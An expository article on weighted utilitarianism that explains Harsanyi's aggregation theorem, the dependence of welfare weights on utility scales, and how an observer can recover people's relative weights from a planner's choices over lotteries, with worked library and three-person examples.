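# Weighted utilitarianism: recovering the weights of people and groups from a social decision rule

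## What weighted utilitarianism says and what a weight is

Weighted utilitarianism is a family of rules for ranking social outcomes. A rule in the family attaches a positive number to each person, multiplies the person's utility from an outcome by that number, and ranks outcomes by the total. For n people and an outcome a, the total is

W(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a),

where uᵢ(a) is person i's utility from a, and wᵢ is person i's welfare weight. Equal weights give the ordinary utilitarian sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, count unequal weights as a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view, though they note that some writers defend the weighted version for its own sake.

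Weights work like exchange rates between people's utilities. If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1, a gain of one unit of utility to person 1 exactly offsets a loss of two units to person 2. A weight has meaning only relative to the other weights and to a stated utility scale that defines a unit for each person.

### Lotteries, utilities and the Pareto condition

Most of the theory concerns choice under risk, because economists can use people's attitudes to risk to put numbers on their preferences. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a town council will build a library on one of three sites: North, Centre or South. A coin flip between North and South is a lottery, and so is building at Centre for certain.

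Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility represents a person's preferences over lotteries as numbers. Ann likes North best and South least, so North gets a utility of 1 and South gets 0. If she finds Centre exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.7 chance of North and a 0.3 chance of South, her utility for Centre is 0.7.

Ranking all lotteries over the three sites by the expected value of these numbers (each outcome's utility times its probability, added up) gives Ann's own ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain why by substitution in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Ann finds Centre as good as a 0.7 chance of North with South otherwise, so a coin flip between Centre and North is as good to her as a 0.85 chance of North with South otherwise (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85). Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of North, and Ann prefers the larger chance.

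The construction works only if Ann's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms. She must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), and her comparisons must be consistent across three or more (transitivity). Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it (independence). If she ranks three lotteries best, middle and worst, she must consider some mixtures of the best and worst better than the middle one and others worse (continuity). The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Scoring South 10 and North 30 would put Centre at 24 without changing Ann's ranking of lotteries.

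A profile lists one preference or utility function for each person. Suppose Bob likes South best and North least, and has a utility of 0.6 for Centre. Ann's and Bob's utilities then form a profile. The council's own ranking of the lotteries is called the social ranking. A social welfare function is a rule that assigns a social ranking to every profile it covers.

Under the Pareto condition, society weakly prefers p to q if everyone does, and strictly prefers p if at least one of those preferences is strict. The coin flip between North and South is worth 0.5 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob, while Centre is worth 0.7 and 0.6. Both prefer Centre, so the council must too. Ann and Bob disagree about North and Centre, so the Pareto condition doesn't determine how the council ranks them, and the ranking depends on the weights. North's social value is 1 times Ann's weight, and Centre's is 0.7 times Ann's weight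 plus 0.6 times Bob's. The council therefore ranks North above Centre only if Ann's weight is more than twice Bob's.

### Three people and four alternatives

In a slightly larger example, three people face four alternatives. Alternative a₁ gives person 1 a utility of 1 and the others 0, a₂ does the same for person 2 and a₃ for person 3, while a₀ gives everyone 0. A planner ranks the alternatives using weights of 2, 1 and 1 for persons 1, 2 and 3, and nobody else knows these weights.

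| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of person 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of person 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of person 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Social value | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Let L be the lottery with a 0.5 chance of a₁ and a 0.25 chance each of a₂ and a₀. Its expected utility is 0.5 for person 1, 0.25 for person 2 and 0 for person 3, so its social value is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 + 1 × 0 = 1.25. Averaging the social values of the alternatives gives the same figure: 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.25. So the planner ranks L below a₁ and above a₂ and a₃.

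### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

It is not obvious why a planner should add at all. A planner could multiply utilities, or attend only to the worst-off person. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the weighted sum from much weaker-looking premises. The version with the Pareto condition appears in Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. Take a profile in which everyone's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, and a social ranking that also satisfies them. The social ranking meets the Pareto condition if and only if, whichever vNM utility functions u₁, …, uₙ and uₛ represent the people and society, there are strictly positive numbers w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that

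uₛ(a) = w₁u₁(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a) + c for every alternative a.

The constant only records where the planner's scale has its zero, and it has no effect on the ranking.

The three-person example is enough to show why the theorem holds. We assume only that the planner satisfies the axioms and the Pareto condition, without using the hidden weights. Let V be the planner's vNM utility, with V(a₀) = 0.

1. Person 1 prefers a₁ to a₀ and the others are indifferent, so by the Pareto condition V(a₁) is positive. Call it w₁. Define w₂ and w₃ likewise from a₂ and a₃.
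2. Now add an alternative that gives person 1 a utility of 0.4 and the others 0. Everyone finds it as good as a 0.4 chance of a₁ with a₀ otherwise. The planner must then be indifferent as well, so its social value is 0.4 × w₁. Social value rises in proportion to person 1's utility.
3. Next add an alternative b that gives persons 1 and 2 a utility of 1 each, and person 3 nothing. Compare a coin flip between b and a₀ with a coin flip between a₁ and a₂. Either way persons 1 and 2 each have an expected utility of 0.5 and person 3 has 0. All three are indifferent, so the planner is too, and half of V(b) equals half of w₁ plus half of w₂. Hence V(b) = w₁ + w₂.

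Repeating these steps for other combinations of utilities gives the weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof is similar and uses the example of fruit for two people. It relies mostly on probabilities. The Pareto condition links benefits received together to benefits received separately with equal chances, and expected utility turns the separate benefits into a sum.

Steps 2 and 3 need outcomes that benefit one person and leave the others unaffected. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's own proof depended on a similar assumption, roughly that individual outcomes can be recombined freely, and that he made it explicit only in 1992. They find the assumption unobjectionable because ethical theory may consider merely possible situations. Border (2017), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, proves the result without Harsanyi's implicit assumptions, using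 a geometric argument about separating hyperplanes.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, say that the original proof contains a mistake and offer one that needs only a table of utilities like the one above, with a row for each person, a column for each alternative and an extra row of 1s. If the column for alternative d equals column a plus column b minus column c, then everyone is indifferent between a coin flip over a and b and a coin flip over c and d. By the Pareto condition the planner is indifferent too, so the planner's utility for d follows the same formula. Peitler and Schlag set aside such dependent columns until the remaining ones are independent. Any planner's utilities on the remaining columns equal some weighted sum of the rows, and the same weights fit the columns set aside. In the four-alternative example no column depends on the others,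 so a weighted sum fits any planner who satisfies the vNM axioms, and the Pareto condition only makes the weights positive.

Harsanyi's 1955 premise was that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. This premise is weaker than the Pareto condition, and on its own it allows weights to be zero or negative. A planner using a negative weight would count a person's gain as a social loss. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that violates the Pareto condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

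The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* disputes that the premises are as modest as they look. It applies the same reasoning to holidays, which have a remoteness and a duration. If the value, remoteness and duration of a lottery over holidays are each the average across those holidays, then the value of a holiday must be a linear function of its remoteness and duration. That is absurd, because someone might care less and less about each extra kilometre. The objection has force when the numbers already measure something else, such as distance or well-being, but less when they are vNM utilities, which are constructed so that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

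The vNM axioms for the planner face a more serious objection. In the three-person example, a coin flip between a₂ and a₃ has a social value of 1, the same as a₂ for certain, although the coin flip gives both people a chance. A planner who cares about fair chances may prefer the coin flip to either alternative. That preference violates the independence axiom, and no set of weights can represent it.

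### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives the form of the social ranking but does not identify the weights. In the three-person example, the weights (2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1000, 1, 1) all satisfy every premise. A planner who gives two of the three people very little weight relative to the third is therefore still a weighted utilitarian, as is one who weights all three equally.

The theorem also applies to only one profile at a time. If Ann comes to like Centre better than North, the council's new ranking must still be a weighted sum, but the weights may change. The economist Amartya Sen criticized Harsanyi's approach partly because the theorem had no version covering many profiles, and Mongin (1994) set out to supply one in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*.

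Sen also objected to the word "utility". A vNM utility function represents preferences over lotteries, and nothing in the axioms makes it a measure of how well off someone is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which each person's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each. In the other, one person has 10 and the other has 0. Total well-being is the same, but total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so a planner who adds utilities with equal weights prefers the equal outcome.

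Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by adding the assumption that a classical utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and extends this ranking to lotteries in line with the vNM axioms and the premise about shared indifference. Given some technical conditions, the welfare numbers must then be vNM utilities, and any other planner who satisfies the theorem's premises ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. Anyone who rejects the extension can still speak of weights, but these are weights on preferences revealed by choices under risk, so a weight of 2 does not by itself mean that someone's well-being counts double.

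### Assigning weights and inferring them

A planner can assign weights in advance, by writing down 2, 1 and 1 for stated reasons, and compute the ranking from them. An observer can instead infer the weights from the planner's judgements, even if the planner has no numbers in mind. In 1955 Harsanyi concluded that a rational person making social choices must "act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility", and the observer recovers these implicit comparisons.

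According to Börgers and Choo, such an observer must see enough choices by each person to infer that person's preferences over lotteries, and enough choices by the planner to infer the social ranking. The planner must also have known the people's preferences when choosing, and the planner's choices must satisfy the Pareto condition. Börgers and Choo call their approach positive rather than normative because it concerns how a planner does compare people, not how a planner should.

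In the three-person example, the observer knows the utilities in the table but not the bottom row, and has to find the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. An answer is a list of positive weights that reproduces all of the planner's judgements and is the only such list apart from its multiples. Multiples are allowed because the weights 20, 10 and 10 give exactly the same ranking of lotteries as 2, 1 and 1.

The observer can learn little about the weights from how the planner ranks outcomes that are certain. Suppose the planner ranks a₁ above a₂, treats a₂ and a₃ as equally good, and ranks both above a₀. The observer can conclude that w₁ is greater than w₂, that w₂ equals w₃, and that all three are positive. The true weights fit these judgements, but so do weights of 1.1, 1 and 1, or 50, 1 and 1. If the planner also prefers the lottery L to a₂, then 0.5w₁ + 0.25w₂ is greater than w₂, so w₁ must be more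 than 1.5 times w₂, which rules out 1.1, 1 and 1 but not 50, 1 and 1.

Even the planner's complete ranking does not always determine the weights. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, the weights are unique only if no person's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. The three-person example meets this condition. In one of their counterexamples, person 3's utility is always twice the sum of the other two people's. The weights 1, 1 and ½ then produce the same social ranking as 4, 4 and −1. An observer who saw every choice the planner could make would still not know whether person 3's utility counts for or against an outcome.

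## Choosing the utility scale before reading a weight

An observer can infer from a planner's choices only the product of a person's welfare weight and the size of the scale on which the observer measures that person's utility. In the three-person example, the planner's weights were 2, 1 and 1 when each person's utility ran from 0 to 1. Suppose the observer now measures person 1's utility from 0 to 2 and keeps the other two scales the same. Alternative a₁ gives person 1 a utility of 2 and must still have a social value of 2, so person 1's weight is now 1. The lottery L gives person 1 an expected utility of 1, and its social value is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25, as before. The weights are now 1, 1 and 1, although the planner's judgements have not changed.

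| Scale for person 1 | Person 1's utility from a₁ | Weights of persons 1, 2 and 3 | Social value of a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0.02, 1, 1 | 2 |

Multiplying a person's utility by k and dividing their weight by k leaves every social value unchanged. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, point out that either everyone's utility has the same unit or each weight must have its own unit, the inverse of that person's utility unit. A weight with its own unit works like a price per kilogram, which converts kilograms into money. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, uses this idea to argue that Harsanyi's weighted sum does not require comparing people's well-being.

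"The planner weights everyone equally" therefore has no meaning until someone names the utility scale. Any planner with positive weights has equal weights on some scale. For example, weights of 1000, 1 and 1 become equal if the observer measures person 1's utility from 0 to 1,000 instead of from 0 to 1. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts for this reason that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, although his theorem always allows an unweighted sum of suitably chosen vNM utilities.

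Comparisons between planners do not have this problem. Suppose a second planner has weights of 1, 1 and 1 on the 0–1 scale. Relative to person 2, the first planner gives person 1 twice the weight that the second planner does. If the observer measures person 1 from 0 to 2, the first planner's weights become 1, 1 and 1, the second's become 0.5, 1 and 1, and the factor is still two. An observer can therefore show that one planner favours person 1 more than another planner does, without settling how to compare person 1's utility with person 2's.

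### The available scales

The 0–1 utility scale gives each person's worst alternative a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. Karni and Weymark interpret differences on this scale as probabilities. If Ann's utility is 0.5 for p and 0.3 for q, moving from q to p is worth as much to her as an extra 0.2 chance of her best alternative instead of her worst. Relative utilitarianism adds up 0–1 utilities with equal weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived this rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

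An observer can compute 0–1 utilities from preferences over lotteries alone. Using them to compare people means treating everyone as having the same capacity for well-being. Karni and Weymark defend this as an ethical stance, following the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that equal capacity rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". The stance is hard to accept when the stakes differ greatly. If one person cares only about the colour of a bus shelter and another's life depends on the decision, the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes is 1 for both.

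The scale also depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose the planner adds an alternative a₄ that benefits person 1 twice as much as a₁ does and gives the others nothing. Person 1's 0–1 utility for a₁ drops from 1 to 0.5. Before the addition, a relative utilitarian preferred a₁, with a total utility of 1, to a lottery that gives a₂ with probability 0.8 and a₀ otherwise, with an expected total of 0.8. After it, the relative utilitarian prefers the lottery, because the total for a₁ has fallen to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind about either option. Karni and Weymark consider such reversals an unsatisfactory feature of relative utilitarianism. The change of scale also affects recovered weights. If the planner with weights of 2, 1 and 1 keeps the old ranking after the addition, the observer has to report 4, 1 and 1.

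Money, or another good that everyone wants, provides a unit that people can see and count. The observer defines one unit of a person's utility as what one more dollar is worth to that person. This is simple if an extra dollar always adds the same amount to a person's utility, but a dollar usually matters more to people who have less money. Economists who infer weights per dollar from a tax system therefore get a mixture of how much the dollar helps a person and how much the planner cares about that help.

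A direct measure of well-being would avoid the mixture, because a weight of 2 would then mean that a person's well-being counts double. Karni and Weymark allow that such a measure might exist, but point out that adding up well-being makes the social ranking sensitive to people's differing capacities for it. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) look for a common unit in consumer choices. They use the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, which the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed as a unit in 1881. On this scale, someone who can detect 20 steps between the worst and best alternatives counts twice as much as someone who can detect 10.

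The observer could also use whatever vNM utilities are available. For example, Ann's might run from 10 to 30 and Bob's from 0 to 1. This needs no further assumptions, and the recovered weights will reproduce the planner's ranking perfectly. But the weights are useless for comparing Ann with Bob, because they depend on the arbitrary units of each person's utility.

### Whether vNM utility measures welfare

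Sen's objection to the word "utility" still applies after the observer has chosen a range for each person's vNM utility. Ann's utility of 0.7 for Centre may mean that Centre gives her 70% of the benefit of North, or that it gives her only half and she dislikes gambling. Her choices among lotteries are the same in both cases.

Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, added that the vNM axioms do not require us to represent preferences with vNM utilities. Suppose the observer squares each person's expected 0–1 utility and calls the results v₁, v₂ and v₃. Each one still ranks lotteries as that person does. The planner with weights of 2, 1 and 1 then ranks lotteries by 2√v₁ + √v₂ + √v₃. The planner's ranking is unchanged, but the formula is not a weighted sum of the new utilities, so the planner has no constant weights on this scale. An extra unit of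 v₁ adds more to the total when v₁ is low than when it is high.

Harsanyi replied that a planner who accepts his axioms will still maximize a weighted sum of vNM utilities, so Sen was only refusing to call the planner a utilitarian. Greaves largely agrees with Harsanyi. She argues that utilitarians before decision theory used "well-being" without settling which of several numerical scales they meant, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make the word precise. The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse tried to justify the vNM scale with formal measurement theory. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, agrees that they identified something he and Sen had overlooked, but does not find their justification ethically compelling.

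Dietrich (2025) sides with Sen in *Welfare vs. Utility*, arguing that vNM utility mixes a person's welfare with their attitude to risks in welfare. He proposes a measure of welfare alone, with which Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The earlier example in which vNM utility is the square root of well-being shows how this can happen. Raising someone from 0 to 5 units of well-being adds about 2.2 to vNM utility, while going from 5 to 10 adds only 0.9. A planner with equal weights on vNM utility therefore values the first five units more than twice as much as the next five. Even if Greaves is right that the dispute is about a word, anyone who reports equal weights has to say whether they apply to vNM utility or to well-being.

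### Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with the classical utilitarian described earlier, whose ranking by total welfare extends to lotteries in line with Harsanyi's premises. Besides this extension, their main theorem needs the following assumptions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms. Utility and welfare change smoothly, without jumps, and small steps can lead from any riskless outcome to any other.
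- The utilitarian's welfare numbers for each person put riskless outcomes in the same order as the person does. They may otherwise differ from vNM utilities.
- People's welfare can vary independently. This fails if, for example, all goods are public and two people have identical tastes.

The extended ranking is a weighted sum of vNM utilities, by Harsanyi's theorem, and it must agree with total welfare on riskless outcomes. Suppose person 1 has a welfare of 3 and person 2 has 7. Raising person 1 to 4 or person 2 to 8 gives the same total, so either change must add the same amount to the weighted sum. If person 2 starts at 2 instead, raising them to 3 must also add the same amount as raising person 1 from 3 to 4. Person 2's steps from 2 to 3 and from 7 to 8 therefore add equal amounts. The same reasoning applies to steps of any size and to every person, so vNM utility must increase linearly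 with welfare. Another planner's weights on welfare are then unique, though they need not be equal.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the ranking extends to lotteries, and the square-root example violates it. A classical utilitarian is indifferent among the two outcomes in that example and a third in which the 10 and the 0 are swapped. No positive weights on the square roots can make all three equally good, so the ranking has no such extension. Anyone who believes that people are averse to risks in their own welfare, as in this example, has to reject the assumption.

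Fleurbaey and Mongin think that Harsanyi could not consistently exempt the utilitarian from the axioms he imposed on every planner. They take more seriously the objection that the axioms themselves are unattractive when society faces risk. Their theorem is therefore a good answer to someone who accepts Harsanyi's axioms and doubts only that they concern utilitarianism, but it gives no independent evidence that people's attitudes to risk track their welfare.

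### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, do not try to measure welfare at all. They ask whether people's utilities could share a unit. Their test is whether some transformation of outcomes, defined without reference to anyone's preferences, raises everyone's utility by the same amount from every starting point. If φₜ(x) is the outcome x after t steps of the transformation, each person's utility must satisfy

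u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

whenever the steps are feasible. Taking t steps and then s more must also lead to the same outcome as taking t + s steps at once.

Their opening example has two goods and quasilinear utilities: each person's utility is the amount of the first good plus a function of the second, which can differ between people. Suppose every resident of a town receives x₁ units of money and the town has x₂ hectares of park. Ann's utility is x₁ + 4√x₂ and Bob's is x₁ + 2√x₂. With 10 units of money and 4 hectares, Ann's utility is 18 and Bob's is 14. Giving each resident three more units of money raises both utilities by 3, whatever the starting point, so money is a common unit. Enlarging the park from 4 to 9 hectares raises Ann's utility by 4 and Bob's by 2, so the extension is worth 4 units of money to her and 2 to him. If the observer doubles Ann's utility function, three more units of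 money raise her utility by 6 and Bob's by 3, so money is no longer a common unit.

Without quasilinear utilities, measuring utility in money can fail to give households a common unit. Caradonna and Raines describe three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 that spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on good 1, and the rest on good 2. Reform A raises the price of good 1 and reform B raises the price of good 2, with the same revenue to a first approximation. Money-metric utility is the amount of money that would make a household equally well off at fixed reference prices. Measured this way, the total loss is about 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, so B looks better. But these utilities have no common unit, while their logarithms have one, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. With logarithms, the total loss is about 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, so A looks better. The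 logarithmic scale is hardly neutral, though, because it treats a 1% loss of income as equally bad for a rich household and a poor one.

For lotteries, a unit can be a change in probabilities. The table applies this to the three-person example, where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the expected 0–1 utilities and every alternative has some chance of occurring.

| What t steps do to a lottery | Utilities that all rise by t | Rule that adds them up |
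|---|---|---|
| Move probability t from a₀ to each of a₁, a₂ and a₃ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Relative utilitarianism |
| Move t/2 from a₀ to a₁, and t from a₀ to each of a₂ and a₃ | 2u₁, u₂, u₃ | Weighted sum with weights 2, 1, 1 |
| Multiply the chances of a₁, a₂ and a₃ by eᵗ, at the expense of a₀ | log u₁, log u₂, log u₃ | Nash rule |

The planner with weights of 2, 1 and 1 is in the second row, and weights everyone equally in that row's unit. Any shift of probability that everyone welcomes can serve as a common unit for vNM utilities, and different shifts lead to different weights. Caradonna and Raines study money prizes, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prize, and obtain relative utilitarianism by using a shift of probability from the worst to the best as the unit.

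The Nash rule ranks lotteries by the product of people's utilities, measured from a shared worst outcome. This is equivalent to ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of those utilities, so a planner who follows the rule has equal and constant weights on the logarithms, but no constant weights on vNM utility. A lottery with a one-third chance each of a₁, a₂ and a₃ has a product of about 0.037, compared with 0.031 for one with chances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The planner therefore prefers the first, while a relative utilitarian is indifferent.

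Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, the only common units are shifts like those in the first two rows, rescalings like the one in the third, and combinations of the two. This result partly answers Weymark, because most other ways of relabelling vNM utilities, such as squaring them, leave no common unit. The observer still has to choose a unit, which Caradonna and Raines say requires further economic or ethical considerations. They do not claim that people whose utilities rise by the same amount feel the same benefit.

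The library example shows how much a weight can depend on the choice of unit. If North and South are the only sites, Ann and Bob have opposite preferences and no common unit exists, because nothing makes both better off. Once Centre is available, moving equal amounts of probability from North and South to Centre benefits both. A shift of 0.1 from each raises Ann's expected 0–1 utility by 0.04 and Bob's by 0.02. If the observer takes this shift as the unit, a planner who weights Ann and Bob equally in that unit gives Ann half of Bob's weight on the 0–1 scale, because the shift raises her 0–1 utility by twice as much.

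## Finding the ratio of two people's weights from an indifference

With everyone's utility on the 0–1 scale, an observer can find the ratio of two people's weights from a single comparison. Börgers and Choo look for two lotteries that the two people rank in opposite order, while the planner and everyone else are indifferent. Since the planner is indifferent, one person's gain times their weight must equal the other's loss times their weight. The gain divided by the loss is therefore the loser's weight divided by the gainer's.

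Suppose the planner in the three-person example is indifferent between a₂ for certain and an even chance of a₁ or a₀. Choosing the lottery over a₂ raises person 1's expected utility from 0 to 0.5 and lowers person 2's from 1 to 0. Person 3 gets 0 either way. Because the planner is indifferent, half a unit for person 1 counts as much as a whole unit for person 2, so person 1's weight is twice person 2's.

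### The revealed marginal rate of substitution

In general, the observer needs lotteries p and q that meet four conditions:

- person i prefers p to q;
- person j prefers q to p;
- everyone else is indifferent between p and q;
- the planner is indifferent between p and q.

The revealed marginal rate of substitution between i and j is i's gain from having p instead of q, divided by j's loss:

MRSᵢⱼ = [uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q)] / [uⱼ(q) − uⱼ(p)].

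Börgers and Choo state the gain and the loss as changes in the chance of each person's best alternative, which come to the same numbers. Because the planner is indifferent, the weighted sums for p and q are equal. The terms for everyone except i and j are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

wᵢ[uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q)] = wⱼ[uⱼ(q) − uⱼ(p)].

Dividing both sides by wᵢ and by j's loss gives MRSᵢⱼ = wⱼ/wᵢ. In the example, the rate between persons 1 and 2 is 0.5/1, so w₂/w₁ = 0.5 and w₁/w₂ = 2.

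The rate, i's gain divided by j's loss, equals wⱼ/wᵢ. A high rate means that person j has the higher weight, because only a large gain to i makes up for a small loss to j. Börgers and Choo's formula and proof both give this ratio, and Karni and Weymark restate it with a stray minus sign. But when Börgers and Choo introduce the definition in words, they mistakenly take a high rate as a sign that person i has the higher weight, which would be true if the rate were wᵢ/wⱼ.

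The third condition keeps other people's interests out of the calculation. Suppose a new alternative gives persons 2 and 3 a utility of 1 each and person 1 a utility of 0. Its social value is 2, so the planner is indifferent between it and a₁. An observer who overlooked person 3 would see that moving to a₁ gains person 1 one unit and loses person 2 one unit, and would wrongly conclude that persons 1 and 2 have equal weights. The indifference implies that w₁ = w₂ + w₃.

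### Why a suitable pair exists

Independent prospects is the condition that, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. Börgers and Choo describe the difference between the two lotteries as a private matter for that person. In the three-person example, each pair consists of a₀ and one other lottery, which is a₁ for person 1, a₂ for person 2, and a₃ for person 3.

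If the condition holds and the planner satisfies the vNM axioms and the Pareto condition, a suitable p and q exist for any two people. Börgers and Choo prove this by combining the private pairs of i and j. They start with a comparison in which only i has a preference, for p, and gradually shift probability until only j has one, for q. By the Pareto condition, the planner prefers p at the start and q at the end. Because the planner's preferences are continuous, the planner is indifferent at some point in between, where i still prefers p and j prefers q.

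The table applies their construction to persons 1 and 2. All the numbers are in twelfths, so the first p gives a₁ with probability 6/12, and a₂ and a₀ with probability 3/12 each.

| Chances of a₁, a₂, a₀ in p | Chances of a₁, a₂, a₀ in q | Person 1's gain from p | Person 2's loss from p | Social values of p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 and 3 |
| 5, 2, 5 | 1, 4, 7 | 4 | 2 | 12 and 6 |
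| 4, 1, 7 | 2, 5, 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 and 9 |
| 3, 0, 9 | 3, 6, 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 and 12 |

The planner is indifferent in the third row, where person 1 gains 2 and person 2 loses 4. The rate is again 0.5.

This pair gives the same ratio as the first because the derivation of wⱼ/wᵢ works for every pair that meets the four conditions. A planner who adds up vNM utilities with fixed weights trades them at the same rate everywhere, whereas a consumer's marginal rate of substitution between goods usually changes with how much of each good the consumer already has. If two pairs gave different rates for the same profile, the planner could not be a weighted utilitarian on that scale.

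### What independent prospects requires

Fleurbaey and Mongin's condition for unique weights is that nobody's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, prove that this condition is equivalent to independent prospects. If person 3's utility is such a sum, then any two lotteries that leave everyone else indifferent also leave person 3 indifferent, so person 3 has no private pair. Conversely, if person 3 has no private pair, then person 3 is indifferent whenever everyone else is. This is Harsanyi's 1955 premise with person 3 in the planner's place, so by his theorem person 3's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

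Coulhon and Mongin also restate a result by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn that Harsanyi's weights are unique if and only if the independent prospects condition holds. In *Uniqueness of the weights in Harsanyi-type theorems*, Amarante (2017) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness differently, from a theorem about when a linear function has only one extension to a larger space.

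Two people can satisfy the condition even if they rank all the certain outcomes in the same order. Suppose the town council can build a park of any size up to one hectare. Ann's utility is now the area in hectares, and Bob's is the square root of the area, so both always prefer the bigger of two parks. A coin flip between no park and one hectare gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, while a park of 0.36 hectares for certain gives Ann 0.36 and Bob 0.6. Ann therefore prefers the coin flip by 0.14, and Bob prefers the certain park by 0.1. If the council is indifferent, the rate between Ann and Bob is 0.14/0.1, so Bob's weight is 1.4 times Ann's.

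The comparison here depends entirely on Ann's and Bob's different attitudes to risk, so Sen's objection applies to the 1.4 with particular force.

### Bounds from strict preferences

Even if the planner never judges two lotteries equally good, each strict preference gives a linear inequality on the weights. If the planner prefers p to q, i's weighted gain is greater than j's weighted loss, so wᵢ/wⱼ is greater than j's loss divided by i's gain. If the planner prefers q, wᵢ/wⱼ is less than that value.

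Suppose the planner prefers a₂ for certain to a 40% chance of a₁ with a₀ otherwise. Then w₂ > 0.4w₁, so w₁/w₂ < 2.5. If the planner also prefers a 60% chance of a₁ with a₀ otherwise to a₂ for certain, then 0.6w₁ > w₂, so w₁/w₂ is greater than about 1.67. Together, these two preferences place the ratio between about 1.67 and 2.5 without requiring the planner to be indifferent between any of the options compared.

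Comparisons that affect more than two people also produce linear inequalities. For example, a planner who prefers a₁ to a coin flip between a₂ and a₃ must have w₁ > 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₃. These comparisons are useful because few real decisions affect only two people. The observer can collect all the inequalities and keep every list of weights that satisfies them.

A single question can also show which of two people has the higher weight. Karni and Weymark prove that, given independent prospects, there is always a pair of lotteries in which j's gain equals k's loss. They start from the two private pairs. Suppose j's pair is worth 0.8 to j and k's is worth 0.5 to k. Mixing j's better lottery with the worse one, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, reduces j's stake to 0.5. The first coin flip is between this mixture and k's worse lottery, and the second is between j's worse lottery and k's better one.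 Choosing the first over the second gains j 0.25 and loses k 0.25. A planner who is indifferent weights them equally, and one who prefers the first gives j the higher weight. The choice between a₁ and a₂ in the three-person example is a question of this kind.

### Narrowing the range by bisection

Once the observer knows who has the higher weight, the observer can use bisection to narrow the range of chances that could produce indifference. If person 1 has the higher weight, the observer offers a choice between a₂ for certain and some chance of a₁, and after each answer tries the middle of the remaining range. If person 2 has the higher weight, the observer swaps a₁ and a₂.

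The table shows five questions put to a different planner, whose true ratio w₁/w₂ is 3. This planner would be indifferent at a one-third chance of a₁.

| Chance of a₁ offered | Planner prefers | Indifference point lies between | w₁/w₂ lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the chance of a₁ | 0 and 0.5 | 2 and infinity |
| 0.25 | a₂ | 0.25 and 0.5 | 2 and 4 |
| 0.375 | the chance of a₁ | 0.25 and 0.375 | 2.67 and 4 |
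| 0.3125 | a₂ | 0.3125 and 0.375 | 2.67 and 3.2 |
| 0.34375 | the chance of a₁ | 0.3125 and 0.34375 | 2.91 and 3.2 |

Each answer halves the range of chances, so ten questions locate the indifference point to within about 0.001. This gives a very precise estimate of the ratio when it is 3, but not when it is extreme. If w₁/w₂ were 1,000, ten questions would place it only between 512 and 1,024.

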